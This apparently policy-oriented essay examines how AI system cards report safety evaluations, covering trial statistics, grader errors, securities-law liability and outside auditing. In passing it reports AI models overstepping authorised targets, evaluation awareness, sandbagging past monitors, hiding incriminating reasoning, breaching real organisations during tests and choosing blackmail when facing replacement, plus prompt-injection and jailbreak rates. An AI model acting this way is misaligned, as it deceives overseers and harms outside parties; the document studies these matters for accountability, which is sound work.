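These figures assume that the trials are independent, which they often are not. If Larch ran five different tasks ten times each, and the model always got the same result on a given task, Larch would in effect have only five observations, and the upper bound would be 45%. A card therefore needs to give the number of tasks and the number of runs of each. Dependence can also make the last column too pessimistic, because a model that lacks one necessary piece of knowledge may fail all 20 attempts for that reason.

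OpenAI made a claim of this kind when it launched Astra. It tested whether models given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond their authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra did so in 0% of cases. Ten cases without overstepping would be good evidence of improvement, since a model that overstepped 48% of the time would produce that result only about once in 700 tries. However, they would leave an upper bound of 26% on Astra's true rate, while 1,000 such cases would lower it to 0.3%. The number of cases therefore matters much more for judging whether Astra ever oversteps than for judging whether it oversteps less than Sol. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI added a caution that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

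Small failure rates also add up when a model runs constantly. Indirect prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material such as a web page to make an agent do something its user never asked for. OpenAI reports that average resistance to these attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra, which cuts the failure rate by a factor of about 18. But if each attempt independently had a 0.21% chance of success, an attacker would have a 19% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and an 88% chance in 1,000. In a different test, with attackers who adapt their strategy as they go, OpenAI counted Astra as successful only if it resisted every attempt in a series, which is a more relevant measure for a user facing a persistent attacker.

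### Whether the scoring is sound

If the questions are a random sample of those Larch might have asked, sampling error gives its score of 58 out of 100 a 95% range of roughly 48 to 68, still well below the danger line of 75. A grading mistake could change the score more. If the questions were open-ended and an automated grader wrongly rejected 20 good answers, the correct score would be 78, above the danger line. Under the standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed, a developer that uses an automated grader must describe it and state whether anyone compared its marks with those of people or other graders.

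Published cards can contain errors. On September 22, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, because it had misconfigured the original runs. The correction did not concern catastrophic risk, but it shows how a dated list of changes helps anyone who relied on the first version see which numbers to check again.

A score can also reflect memory if the model saw the test material during training. This would exaggerate the model's ability on a test of weapons knowledge, so a low score would be more reassuring, but on a test of good behaviour it would make the model look safer than it is. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) found that none of 13 companies adequately disclosed how much their training data overlapped with their tests.

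OpenAI has since done some of this. In one test of Astra's resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals, half the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. OpenAI also revised the card to identify which alignment evaluations it had built after training.

### Whether the model behaves the same way in use

Even a well-designed and well-scored test can mislead if the model detects that it is being tested. Developers admit they cannot rule this out. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) refers to technology that may increasingly have "the ability to detect and manipulate testing" when it explains why the company could not guarantee that it would always meet its own recommendations on misaligned systems.

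OpenAI checks Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before it answers, for metagaming and oversight gaming. In metagaming, the model reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. In oversight gaming, it also acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the result. A model that remarks on a test and then does the task as usual does little damage to the evidence. But OpenAI stresses that it can measure only what the model writes down, and a model may suspect a test without mentioning it.

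Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of Astra samples at high reasoning effort. How this awareness affects a conclusion depends on what the test measures. Suppose Larch ran 50 trials to see whether its model would sabotage a task, saw no sabotage, and then discovered that the model had suspected a test in 20 of them. If those 20 are not evidence of how the model behaves when it thinks the task is real, Larch has only 30 useful trials, and the upper bound on the sabotage rate rises from 5.8% to 9.5%. Suspicion matters less in a test of whether the model can solve a hard chemistry problem, because a model that lacks the ability will fail whether or not it suspects a test.

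The model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform, it could do so without the company's monitors detecting it. These adversarial tests show that the model can hide an ability when told to, but not that it does so without being told to. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra was hiding its reasoning inside ordinary-looking text.

In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitoring flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. This may be a large improvement, but OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, so some of the difference could come from misbehaviour that is harder to see. Someone who read only the first result would be more confident in the improvement than the evidence allows. OpenAI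 put both results in the summary at the front of the card, where readers are likely to see them together.

### When the company drew the line

Suppose Larch's danger line was 55, and Larch raised it to 75 after the model scored 58. Larch could truthfully report on the card that the model scored below the line, but anyone who knew about the change would suspect that Larch had made it to get the model released. Larch may have had a good reason, such as new evidence that experts score 75, so the card should give the old line, the date of the change and the reason for it.

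None of the three reports that Reed and colleagues studied specified which results would have led to a different conclusion. Anthropic came closest by publishing a threshold for each test of Claude Opus 4, but it did not explain how the tests would combine into an overall judgement. Reed and colleagues think developers should publish in advance a set of results that would suggest an unexpectedly high risk, and should be free to revise it as they learn. This is a reasonable compromise, because a binding score could force a bad decision when the tests are immature, while publishing expectations first at least lets readers see when a company changes its mind.

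A threshold also needs some connection to the real world. Google DeepMind compared its Gemini 2.5 Pro model with earlier Gemini models on six chemical and biological tests. Readers could see that the new model was better than the old ones but not how close it was to a human expert. When Reed and colleagues added experts' published scores, Gemini was ahead on three tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The virology comparison is skewed in the model's favor because the experts had taken the harder version of the test. Even so, performing about as well as an expert suggests a very different level of danger than performing somewhat better than an earlier model.

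### Whether customers get the safeguards that were in the test

A company that tests a model to find out what it can do should turn the safeguards off. McCaslin and colleagues note that testing a model only with safeguards in place can make it look less dangerous than it would be once someone finds a jailbreak. To find out how well its safeguards work, the company should test the ones it will release.

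One system card can include tests run with and without a product's safeguards. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests on Astra without the additional filters that customers face, so the results probably understate how well the whole product resists attack. It tested the model's behaviour towards users under 18 with the protections for that age group switched on. OpenAI states the set-up in both cases, so readers can tell which safeguards each result reflects.

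The most damaging fact for a published evaluation to omit would be that the company tested a strict filter and released a looser one. For example, a test of Fable 5.1's filters would provide little evidence about what a user could get Mythos 5.1 to do, because Mythos 5.1 has looser filters.

Of the 13 companies that Wan and colleagues studied, only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI reported how effective their safeguards were, and none gave outsiders enough detail to repeat the tests.

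### How published frameworks and reports score

Researchers have graded these documents in three main ways. In one, Stelling and colleagues scored companies' safety frameworks against a set of criteria, and the median score was 18%. A company that matched the industry's best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median.

Copying the best existing practice would help a company least with producing evidence, since it would still score only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk, compared with 75% on governance. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because its thresholds used words such as "severe" without any way to measure them. The study graded whether a commitment was present, so a company could score well by clearly promising to run a poor test.

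The STREAM standard has 28 criteria for system cards, in six groups: the test's relevance to a real threat, its design and grading, elicitation, the model's performance, a comparison such as human scores, and the interpretation of the results. STREAM draws on consultations with 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups. Like the study of frameworks, it grades the reporting, not the quality of the test.

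Reed and colleagues applied it to the o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reports. For most tests, two analysts graded each criterion separately, the three authors settled disagreements together, and the companies could object before the grades became final. Of the 23 criteria in their tally, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were partly met by at least one, and seven were not met by any. Individual tests met fewer criteria, with Claude Opus 4's best-documented test at least partly meeting 11 of 23 applicable criteria and Gemini's meeting five of 19.

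The three authors also helped write the standard, so they were grading companies against their own idea of good reporting. All three reports came out before the standard existed. The authors chose them because they were among the most detailed available, so reporting in the rest of the industry was probably worse at the time. They also thought that reporting was improving, so the grades are a poor guide to what OpenAI or Anthropic publishes now.

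In the broader Foundation Model Transparency Index, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, on topics from training data to energy use. Two people scored each indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then respond, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average. IBM scored highest, with 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each.

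The average fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025, which Wan and colleagues describe as a deterioration. Part of the fall probably comes from changes in the method. They replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, left only nine unchanged, and made several others stricter. They also added companies they had not scored before, and only seven companies submitted their own reports, half as many as the year before. But there is some direct evidence of decline. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computing power and energy it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025.

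The safety test results are more useful here than the total scores. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Only IBM gave enough detail for an outsider to repeat its risk tests. Seven companies disclosed thresholds for unacceptable risk, and five named the outside parties they had hired to evaluate it. On the five indicators about risk, Anthropic and OpenAI each scored 60%, Google and Meta each scored 20%, and xAI scored 0%. A company can earn these scores by fully describing a weak test. The scores cover models from the first half of 2025, such as Claude 4 and o3.

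### What a company may reasonably leave out

Companies aren't expected to publish everything they know about how their models could help make a weapon. Brundage and colleagues write that many details about safety and security are legitimately confidential, but that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld bad results. Readers need to know that something was left out before they can judge whether the omission was justified or merely convenient for the company.

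Anthropic's policy allows it to redact its periodic risk reports to comply with the law or to protect intellectual property, public safety or privacy, among other reasons. The company aims to explain each redaction briefly. It considers a report "significantly redacted" if someone reading only the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with the conclusions. This is a good test for system cards too. But Anthropic's own leaders and trustees decide whether a report meets the definition, and even if it does, the policy requires an external review only if the report also covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. The reviewers would then say whether any redaction was material to their disagreements with the company.

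Under STREAM, a developer may leave a dangerous detail out of its report if it shows the detail to an independent third party and includes that party's statement in the report.

The table below applies these ideas to a system card whose conclusion is that catastrophic risk is low. "Material" has its legal meaning. The classifications are judgements about typical cases, and unusual facts could change any of them.

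| What the card leaves out | How to treat it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The released model has tools or training that make it much more capable than the tested one | Likely material | The results describe a weaker model than the one people can use |
| No test covered one of the main dangers in the conclusion | Likely material | Readers will assume that a general conclusion rests on tests of each main danger |
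| The model refused many questions, and the company scored the refusals as failures | Likely material | The low score may show unwillingness, which a jailbreak can remove |
| The company ran the test many times and reported only the most reassuring run | Likely material | The published score is not typical of the model |
| The company raised the danger line after seeing the score | Likely material | The model would have failed under the original rule |
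| The model behaved worse when it believed nobody was testing it | Likely material | Its good behaviour in tests no longer predicts its behaviour in use |
| The company released weaker filters than it tested | Likely material | The card credits the product with protection it lacks |
| The number of trials | Material only in context | It decides how much a result of zero means, but matters little if the model clearly crossed the line |
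| How human experts scored | Material only in context | Readers need it to interpret a middling score, but less so if the model got almost nothing right |
| A grading error | Material only in context | It matters if the correct score would cross the line or change the trend |
| Overlap between the training data and the test | Material only in context | It can make a model look safer in a test of behaviour, but more dangerous in a test of knowledge |
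| Remarks by the model that it might be in a test | Material only in context | They weaken evidence about behaviour more than evidence that the model lacks an ability |
| Test questions and answers that would help someone make a weapon | Legitimately withheld for security | One redacted example and an outsider's statement can show what the test was like |
| The exact wording of a jailbreak that still works | Legitimately withheld for security | Publishing it would help attackers, but the company should still disclose that the safeguard can fail and roughly how often |
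| The detailed rules that trigger a filter or monitor | Legitimately withheld for security | Attackers could use them to avoid detection, while readers mainly need to know how well the system works |

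## Safety evaluations as statements to investors

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026, ten days before the public could buy its shares. After that, investors could use the unchanged safety findings released with the models to judge what the shares were worth, and could sue under Rule 10b-5 if a misleading finding cost them money.

### How a system card reaches the market

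A developer cannot avoid Rule 10b-5 by writing for researchers, because investors also read technical documents or pay analysts to read them. Even if researchers later correct a mistake in a published result, securities law treats the original version as a statement that people may have traded on.

Anthropic published a risk update on Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and revised it three days later to clarify that testers had attacked only one key component of the system that monitors the model. If a listed company did this, an investor who bought shares between the two versions might bring a claim over the original wording. The claim would probably fail, because a quick, public correction suggests that nobody meant to deceive. Slower corrections are harder to defend. In August 2025 Anthropic published the correct figures for one test of Claude Opus 4 in a later model's card, but left the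 wrong ones in the original card for another four weeks.

Section 11 covers only the registration statement. A company listing for the first time generally cannot incorporate other documents into it by reference, and companies usually state that their websites are not part of it. The system card for Fable 5.2 therefore falls outside section 11, except for any findings that Anthropic copied into the filing.

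That could change later, because a company that has filed regular reports for a year can often sell more shares using a shorter form that automatically incorporates those reports. If Anthropic described a safety finding in its annual report and then sold shares this way, section 11 would cover that description, but not a description of the same finding on Anthropic's website.

### What Anthropic told investors

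Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the SEC. The first public version, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), followed on October 26. The company amended it on November 2, filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on November 17, and set the share price the next day. Section 11 applies to the statement as it stood when it took effect, so an investor suing over a sentence in an earlier version would have to show that the sentence was still there at that point.

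*Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) quotes a draft of the filing that Reuters reviewed in September. In the draft, Anthropic said that models' potential awareness of being evaluated creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". It also said that models sometimes develop unexpected abilities in training, which it might discover only after releasing the model and suffering a serious incident.

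The draft also explained why Anthropic keeps releasing models despite these limits. New models drive customers' use of its products, and therefore its revenue, and the company said that staying at the frontier inherently involves a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases. It described safety work as resource-intensive, with uncertain returns. Investors could learn from this that the people who decide whether a model is safe enough to release also have a strong financial reason to release it.

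In the public version of Anthropic's IPO filing, 93 of the 335 pages cover risk factors, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic warned that AI-assisted research could speed up progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic also said a model used to build its successors could pass on flaws that would be "difficult to detect or remediate", and that models could act against a user's intent, for example by gaining access to other organisations' systems.

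The November 2 amendment was more specific. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes a new passage saying that Anthropic "may imminently meet" its scaling policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. The company based this on internal estimates and its expectations for future models. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic had not found that any current model exceeded the threshold, but was still evaluating the data. Anthropic also admitted that it had not always noticed promptly when its research sped up, and said it might revise the policy to keep humans in control of developing frontier models.

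Investors who are told about a possible change in advance can ask what it would mean. An earlier change was harder to find. Anthropic promised in 2023 to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time a model reached the third, but later dropped the promise. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the main version history on Anthropic's website did not explicitly mention this, although a marked-up document linked from the same page did. An investor who reads that a company "follows its scaling policy" needs to know which version the company means.

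### Different words for different readers

Anthropic has elsewhere described evaluation awareness as a less serious problem. Testers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed this awareness in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated assessment. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic did not think this undermined its judgement that the model was safe. The company called it an urgent sign that its tests needed to be more realistic.

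Both statements can be honest, because one concerned a single model in 2025 and the other concerned the company's ability to assess models in general a year later. The evidence may also have changed. *Evaluation Awareness* (hugobowne) reports that Claude Mythos Preview commented on being tested about 30% more often than Claude Opus 4.6 did, although Anthropic attributed this mainly to more refusals and a change in how the model phrased them.

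The documents also have different purposes. A system card explains why the company thought it could release a model. A risk factor helps protect the company if something goes wrong, so its lawyers have good reason to prefer strong wording. The difference between the documents would be a legal problem if the staff behind a reassuring system card had privately thought the model's awareness made their tests useless. No public evidence shows that Anthropic's staff thought this.

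Investors who read the technical documents would already have known about many of the limits. In a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) put a caveat about its sabotage tests under the heading "We lack high confidence in our elicitation of these capabilities". A company could cite such documents to argue, as Massey tried to, that the truth was already public.

The prospectus and Anthropic's August risk report also give different but compatible accounts of how large the danger is. The prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" that advanced AI in general could pose without enough safeguards and oversight. The risk report assessed the company's own models with their safeguards, and put the risk of catastrophic harm from those models working against the company's wishes at "low".

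Critics have mostly complained that the filing says too little. Mowshowitz wrote that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that Anthropic was downplaying the danger "quite a lot" to sound like a normal company. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, thinks AI needs a second kind of prospectus, since this one says little about the risks to people other than investors. Their objections concern the filing's emphasis and purpose, and neither writer alleges securities fraud.

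A risk factor can also work as advertising. 凤凰网's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) notes that sceptics may see the warning about accelerating research as a sales pitch, because a model that can improve itself would be extremely valuable. If a company exaggerated an ability in this way, investors could overpay for its shares, and calling the ability a risk would not necessarily protect the company.

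### Risks that have already happened

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has twice let investors sue a technology company for describing something as a possibility after it had happened.

In the first case, Google discovered in March 2018 that a software flaw in Google+, its social network, had exposed users' private profile data to outside developers for about three years. Staff warned in an internal memo that disclosing this would probably attract regulators, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, did not disclose it. Alphabet had earlier warned investors that privacy and security problems could harm its business, and in April and July it told them that its risk factors had not materially changed. In *In re Alphabet* (2021), the court held that the April and July statements could mislead investors, even though Google had by then fixed the flaw.

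In the second case, *In re Facebook* (2023), Facebook had warned that improper access to users' data could harm its business. It already knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had improperly obtained many users' data. Facebook argued that the warning was about harm to its business, which had not yet happened. The majority rejected this argument because Facebook had presented the improper access itself as hypothetical. One judge disagreed on this point. The Supreme Court agreed to review the ruling but dismissed the case in November 2024 without deciding it, so the ruling still binds federal trial courts in California. Some other appeals courts are more lenient towards companies.

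The same distinction matters when an AI developer warns that an escaped model could damage its reputation, because the escape and the damage are separate events. Under *Facebook*, the developer could be liable for presenting the escape as hypothetical after it happened, even if no customer had left.

### The July 2026 intrusions

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the incidents went back to April and involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. Anthropic had set up the tests incorrectly. Mythos 5 had also published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 systems. Eastern Eye's *Anthropic devoted 80 pages of its IPO filing to warning investors* adds that Anthropic had deliberately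 removed safeguards for the tests and later expanded its analysis and safety measures.

These intrusions match the risk that a model could gain access to other organisations' systems. That risk had already occurred by October, so a filing that said only that it "could" occur would raise the issue from *Alphabet* and *Facebook*. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, the registration statement cited the recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of what can go wrong when AI acts on its own. It therefore told investors that the risk had already occurred, as the rule requires.

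The timing also helps Anthropic. Alphabet and Facebook had not told investors about the events in question. Anthropic published its account almost three months before the public filing, and the press covered it. Even if the filing had left the incidents out, the company could have argued that investors already knew about them.

A vaguer disclosure might not have been enough. If Larch had told investors that its models had "shown unexpected behaviour during security testing", the statement would have been true whether a model had broken into three companies or printed the wrong file name. Readers would probably imagine something closer to the wrong file name, so the statement could be a half-truth. Larch would have a worse problem if it mentioned three intrusions but left out a fourth, much more serious one that it knew about. No source alleges that Anthropic did either of these things.

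Blackmail is a less clear example. The prospectus warned that models could show behaviour "resembling blackmail", but The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced* had reported in May 2025 that Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 84% of runs of one test. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors* pointed out that the filing listed some behaviours as possibilities even though they had already been reported.

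An investor could argue that this risk had also happened. Anthropic could reply that the engineer was fictional and that the harm readers would presumably worry about, blackmail outside a test, had not occurred. It had also published the result itself. A court would probably find the wording harmless, but Anthropic could easily have avoided the question by adding "as some of our models have done in tests".

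The November amendment's passage on accelerating research shows how to write such a warning. Anthropic said there that it had already missed accelerations and might miss more. It also distinguished its current models, none of which it had judged to be over the threshold, from future ones. If a model crosses the threshold next year, the passage will still have been true when Anthropic wrote it, but the company could not safely repeat it.

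### What employees say in public

Anthropic's employees have sometimes expressed more alarm than the company has in its official documents. Wang and Soni report that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, put the probability that AI could kill humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Does his estimate show that Anthropic did not believe its own assessment of the risk as "low"?

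It is weak evidence of that, because a researcher could hold both views without contradiction. Hubinger's estimate, as Reuters gives it, refers to AI in general, including other companies' models and systems that do not exist yet, while Anthropic's judgement covers its own models at a particular date. A 10% risk over ten years is about 1% a year if it is spread evenly, and someone who expects AI to become much more powerful would put most of it in the later years.

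The report also leaves open whether Hubinger meant that AI might kill some people or everyone, so a lawyer who wanted to use the estimate as evidence would need his original words and the question he was answering. News summaries of a warning by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, show the same problem. An Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News says he thought that in six to 12 months AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents powerful enough to seize the whole internet. Tom's Hardware says he warned that a botnet could take over the internet in about a year. The first describes an ability, but readers could easily take the second as a forecast of an attack.

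Amodei's beliefs are much stronger evidence of what the company believed than Hubinger's are, because he gives final approval to its risk reports and a chief executive has to sign the registration statement. If he had told colleagues that a particular model was likely to cause a catastrophe while approving a report that called the risk low, investors would have good evidence that the report's opinion was insincere. A public warning about where the technology is heading is very different because it isn't about a particular model, and it also gives investors the information they would otherwise accuse the company of hiding.

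An employee's view would matter more if it concerned a model the company was selling and if managers had left it out of an assessment the employee had worked on.

### SpaceX and OpenAI

SpaceX, which owns xAI, spent about 38 of the 277 pages in the main part of its prospectus on risk factors, according to Wang and Soni. That is 14%, compared with 28% for Anthropic's public filing. The difference does not show that SpaceX hid anything. A longer list may contain more repetition, and SpaceX's 38 pages also had to cover rockets and satellites. It would be more useful to compare whether each company's prospectus disclosed the safety incidents and test results the company knew about.

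The same finding may also matter less to SpaceX's investors than to Anthropic's. Claude is most of what Anthropic sells, so a result that forced the company to withdraw its best model would affect the whole business. If SpaceX had to withdraw a Grok model, it would still have its other businesses. A system card for Grok could therefore contain a false statement that was important to users but immaterial to someone buying SpaceX shares.

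OpenAI has not listed its shares, and Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka devi halka arz öncesi güncel finansal tablolarını açıkladı* says its offering is expected in 2027. Until then it has no registration statement that could create liability under section 11, but Rule 10b-5 also protects people who buy shares privately. The blood-testing company Theranos never listed either, but the SEC sued it in 2018 for misleading investors about its technology. In 2022 a jury convicted its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors and acquitted her on the charges of defrauding patients.

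Investors in private companies usually cannot use the presumption that a market price reflects public statements, so an investor in OpenAI would have to show that they personally relied on a misleading claim. A fund investing billions can protect itself by asking for the test records and getting written promises about them, but an employee who buys a few shares has much less power to do this.

### SEC review and lawsuits

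The SEC's staff reviewed Anthropic's filing before the sale, but according to the cover page, the agency has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". Telling investors otherwise is a crime. The staff check whether a company has made the required disclosures clearly, but do not repeat its safety tests.

SEC staff may have asked about Anthropic's safety claims. The company amended its confidential draft five times before October, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*, which compares the drafts to guess what the staff questioned. These are only guesses because a company can also change its wording after new events or on its own initiative. Anthropic might have added the passage on accelerating research for any of these reasons. The SEC normally publishes its comment letters no sooner than 20 business days after a registration takes effect, which here means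 about mid-December 2026. As of early December, no letter about Anthropic's safety evaluations and no investor lawsuit over them was publicly known.

### Whether investors care

The best argument that safety evaluations are material is that their results can determine whether a company may sell its product. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16,956 million, or about $184 million a day. If a test result forced it to withdraw a model that brings in a fifth of this revenue for six weeks, it would lose about $1.5 billion, more than its operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter.

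Few of its costs would fall at the same time. Rijo reports that the company had commitments of about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. It owes much of this whether or not it uses the capacity. The threat is also realistic, because the United States government restricted access to two of the company's models in June.

However, $1.5 billion is only 0.1% of the $1.5 trillion valuation that Anthropic was seeking. An investor who expects decades of growth might ignore one bad quarter. The result would matter much more if it suggested that later models would face the same restrictions.

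Some evidence suggests that investors focus more on other things than on safety evaluations. 凤凰网 observed that most of the interest in the November amendment went to the financial results. Before Anthropic's filing, PitchBook (2026), which analyses companies for investors, scored the company on matters such as governance and dependence on a few suppliers. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies public offerings, told CBS News that companies going public commonly list a wide range of risks, so readers may skim them. Investors bought more than $107 billion of shares after 93 pages of warnings, but this does not show that they ignored the warnings, since they might have paid more without them.

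Share prices may not show whether a safety finding was material. Suppose Anthropic's shares typically move by 3% a day for ordinary reasons. A single day's fall would have to be about 6% before a statistician could be reasonably confident that it was not chance. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, that is $90 billion. A safety finding that reduced the company's value by $10 billion would be indistinguishable from ordinary price movements. A finding can be material without a measurable fall in the price, but investors who cannot find one will struggle to prove their losses.

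The most extreme risks may affect a company's share price least. Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone. Investors cannot profit from predicting that outcome and have no reason to demand a lower price because of it. The share price could therefore depend more on whether a filter annoys customers than on a small chance of human extinction.

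This makes specific findings more likely to be material than general warnings. A warning that AI could be catastrophic adds little to what investors have already heard from Anthropic's founders. If the company discloses that its next model has crossed the novel-weapons threshold and that it cannot sell the model until it has built new safeguards, investors learn that a product will be late and more expensive. Such findings usually appear first in a system card or an internal report, so the safety information most useful to investors may never enter the registration statement.

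## What outside checking adds to a self-assessment

Listed companies in the United States must already combine a self-assessment with an outside check, but only for their finances. Congress introduced this rule in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal. Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing. A safety audit of an AI developer could have the same problems, with managers judging their own work and auditors depending on those managers for income.

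### How attestation works in finance

Section 404(a) of the Act requires a company's managers to assess its internal controls over financial reporting every year. These are the procedures that keep errors and fraud out of the accounts, such as a rule that nobody may both approve and record a payment. Managers may not call the controls effective if they find a material weakness, a flaw that leaves a reasonable possibility of a material error in the accounts.

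Section 404(b) adds an independent auditor's formal opinion, called an attestation. The auditor tests the controls directly rather than only reviewing what the managers wrote. Smaller companies are exempt from the attestation but not from the self-assessment, so researchers can compare companies with and without an outside check.

*Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) estimates that exempting small companies from outside audits of their internal controls saved them $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014. But some exempt companies reported sound controls when they probably had weak ones. The study estimates that leaving those weaknesses unrepaired lowered future earnings by $719 million, and that a $935 million fall in share values was delayed because investors did not know about the problems. The two losses may overlap, but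 the first alone is nearly twice the saving. These estimates come from a statistical model, since unreported weaknesses cannot be observed directly.

Bedard and Graham (2011) used auditors' own records in *Detection and Severity Classifications of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Internal Control Deficiencies* and found that auditors had detected about three quarters of the internal control flaws that companies had not yet fixed. The companies were legally required to look for the same flaws.

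Anthropic will need an attestation too, generally starting with its second annual report as a listed company. The auditor will examine how Anthropic records its revenue from Claude, but not how it tested Claude for weapons risks.

### The Gujarat experiment

Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, as Vale did with the firms that certified its dams. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) tested what happens when companies no longer choose or pay their auditors.

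The Indian state of Gujarat requires many of its most polluting factories to have an outside auditor measure their emissions each year and report to the state regulator. Under the old system, each factory picked its auditor, negotiated the fee and paid it directly. The two-year experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen at random, stayed in the old system.

For the rest, the researchers and the regulator made several changes at once. They assigned auditors to factories at random. They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, so a factory could not reward a favourable report or punish a bad one. Independent teams repeated the measurements at a random sample of factories, and the auditors knew this would happen. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

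Auditors reported that 7% of factories in the old system broke the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the reported readings fell just below the legal limit. Across all the pollutants in the study, about 29% of readings falsely showed compliance.

Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report compliance falsely. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time became more truthful at the factories with the new rules but kept reporting falsely at the others. This suggests that the auditors already knew how to measure pollution but had lacked a reason to report it accurately.

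Pollution from the factories also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, about a fifth of the typical spread between factories. The largest reductions came from the worst polluters, which risked the most from an honest report because the regulator could order serious offenders to close.

The experiment cannot show precisely how much each change contributed, because factories got most of them together. A government that copied only the central fund, without the repeat measurements, might get a much smaller improvement.

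### What an auditor could verify at an AI developer

An auditor with access to Larch's records could answer many of the questions its system card leaves open. Test logs would show whether 58 was Larch's only score or the lowest of ten. Other records would show whether Larch tested the version it released, and whether the danger line was already set at 75 when the test began. Interviews might reveal that a specialist had objected to the conclusion.

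The auditor could also repeat some of the tests, as the independent teams did in Gujarat. Suppose Larch publishes 40 results, three of them false, and an outside team repeats eight chosen at random. The team has about a 50% chance of picking at least one false result. If it repeats 20, the chance rises to 88%. Even the smaller sample might deter a company that has a lot to lose from being caught.

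No auditor can yet certify that a model is safe. Auditors in Gujarat could measure smoke with an instrument and compare it with a legal limit, and financial auditors have detailed accounting standards, but AI auditors have nothing comparable to apply. An outside team may also be no better than the developer at bringing out a model's hidden abilities.

An auditor could therefore truthfully report that Larch followed its framework and that its data match its system card, even if the framework required only a multiple-choice test. Readers would still not know whether the framework's requirements were adequate.

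Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify a company's claims and also to evaluate its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice, using measures the auditors choose. An auditor could then report that multiple-choice questions are a poor test of whether a model can guide laboratory work. That finding would be expert opinion, so the auditor should keep it separate in the audit report from the facts they have checked.

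### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same conclusion from very different evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence readers can place in an audit.

AAL-1 matches the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's word, and examines risks across the whole organisation, including those from models that only employees use. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

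Auditors at the third and fourth levels take progressively less for granted. At AAL-4, they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Neither level is technically or organisationally feasible yet, and Brundage and colleagues call for research and pilot projects to make them so.

If Larch announced that "independent auditors confirmed our safety findings", many readers would assume the auditors had searched for deception. An AAL-1 label would prevent that misunderstanding by showing that the auditors had mostly worked from what Larch gave them. A high level would not mean that a model was safe, because an AAL-4 audit could show with great confidence that it was dangerous.

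### Evaluators inside the company

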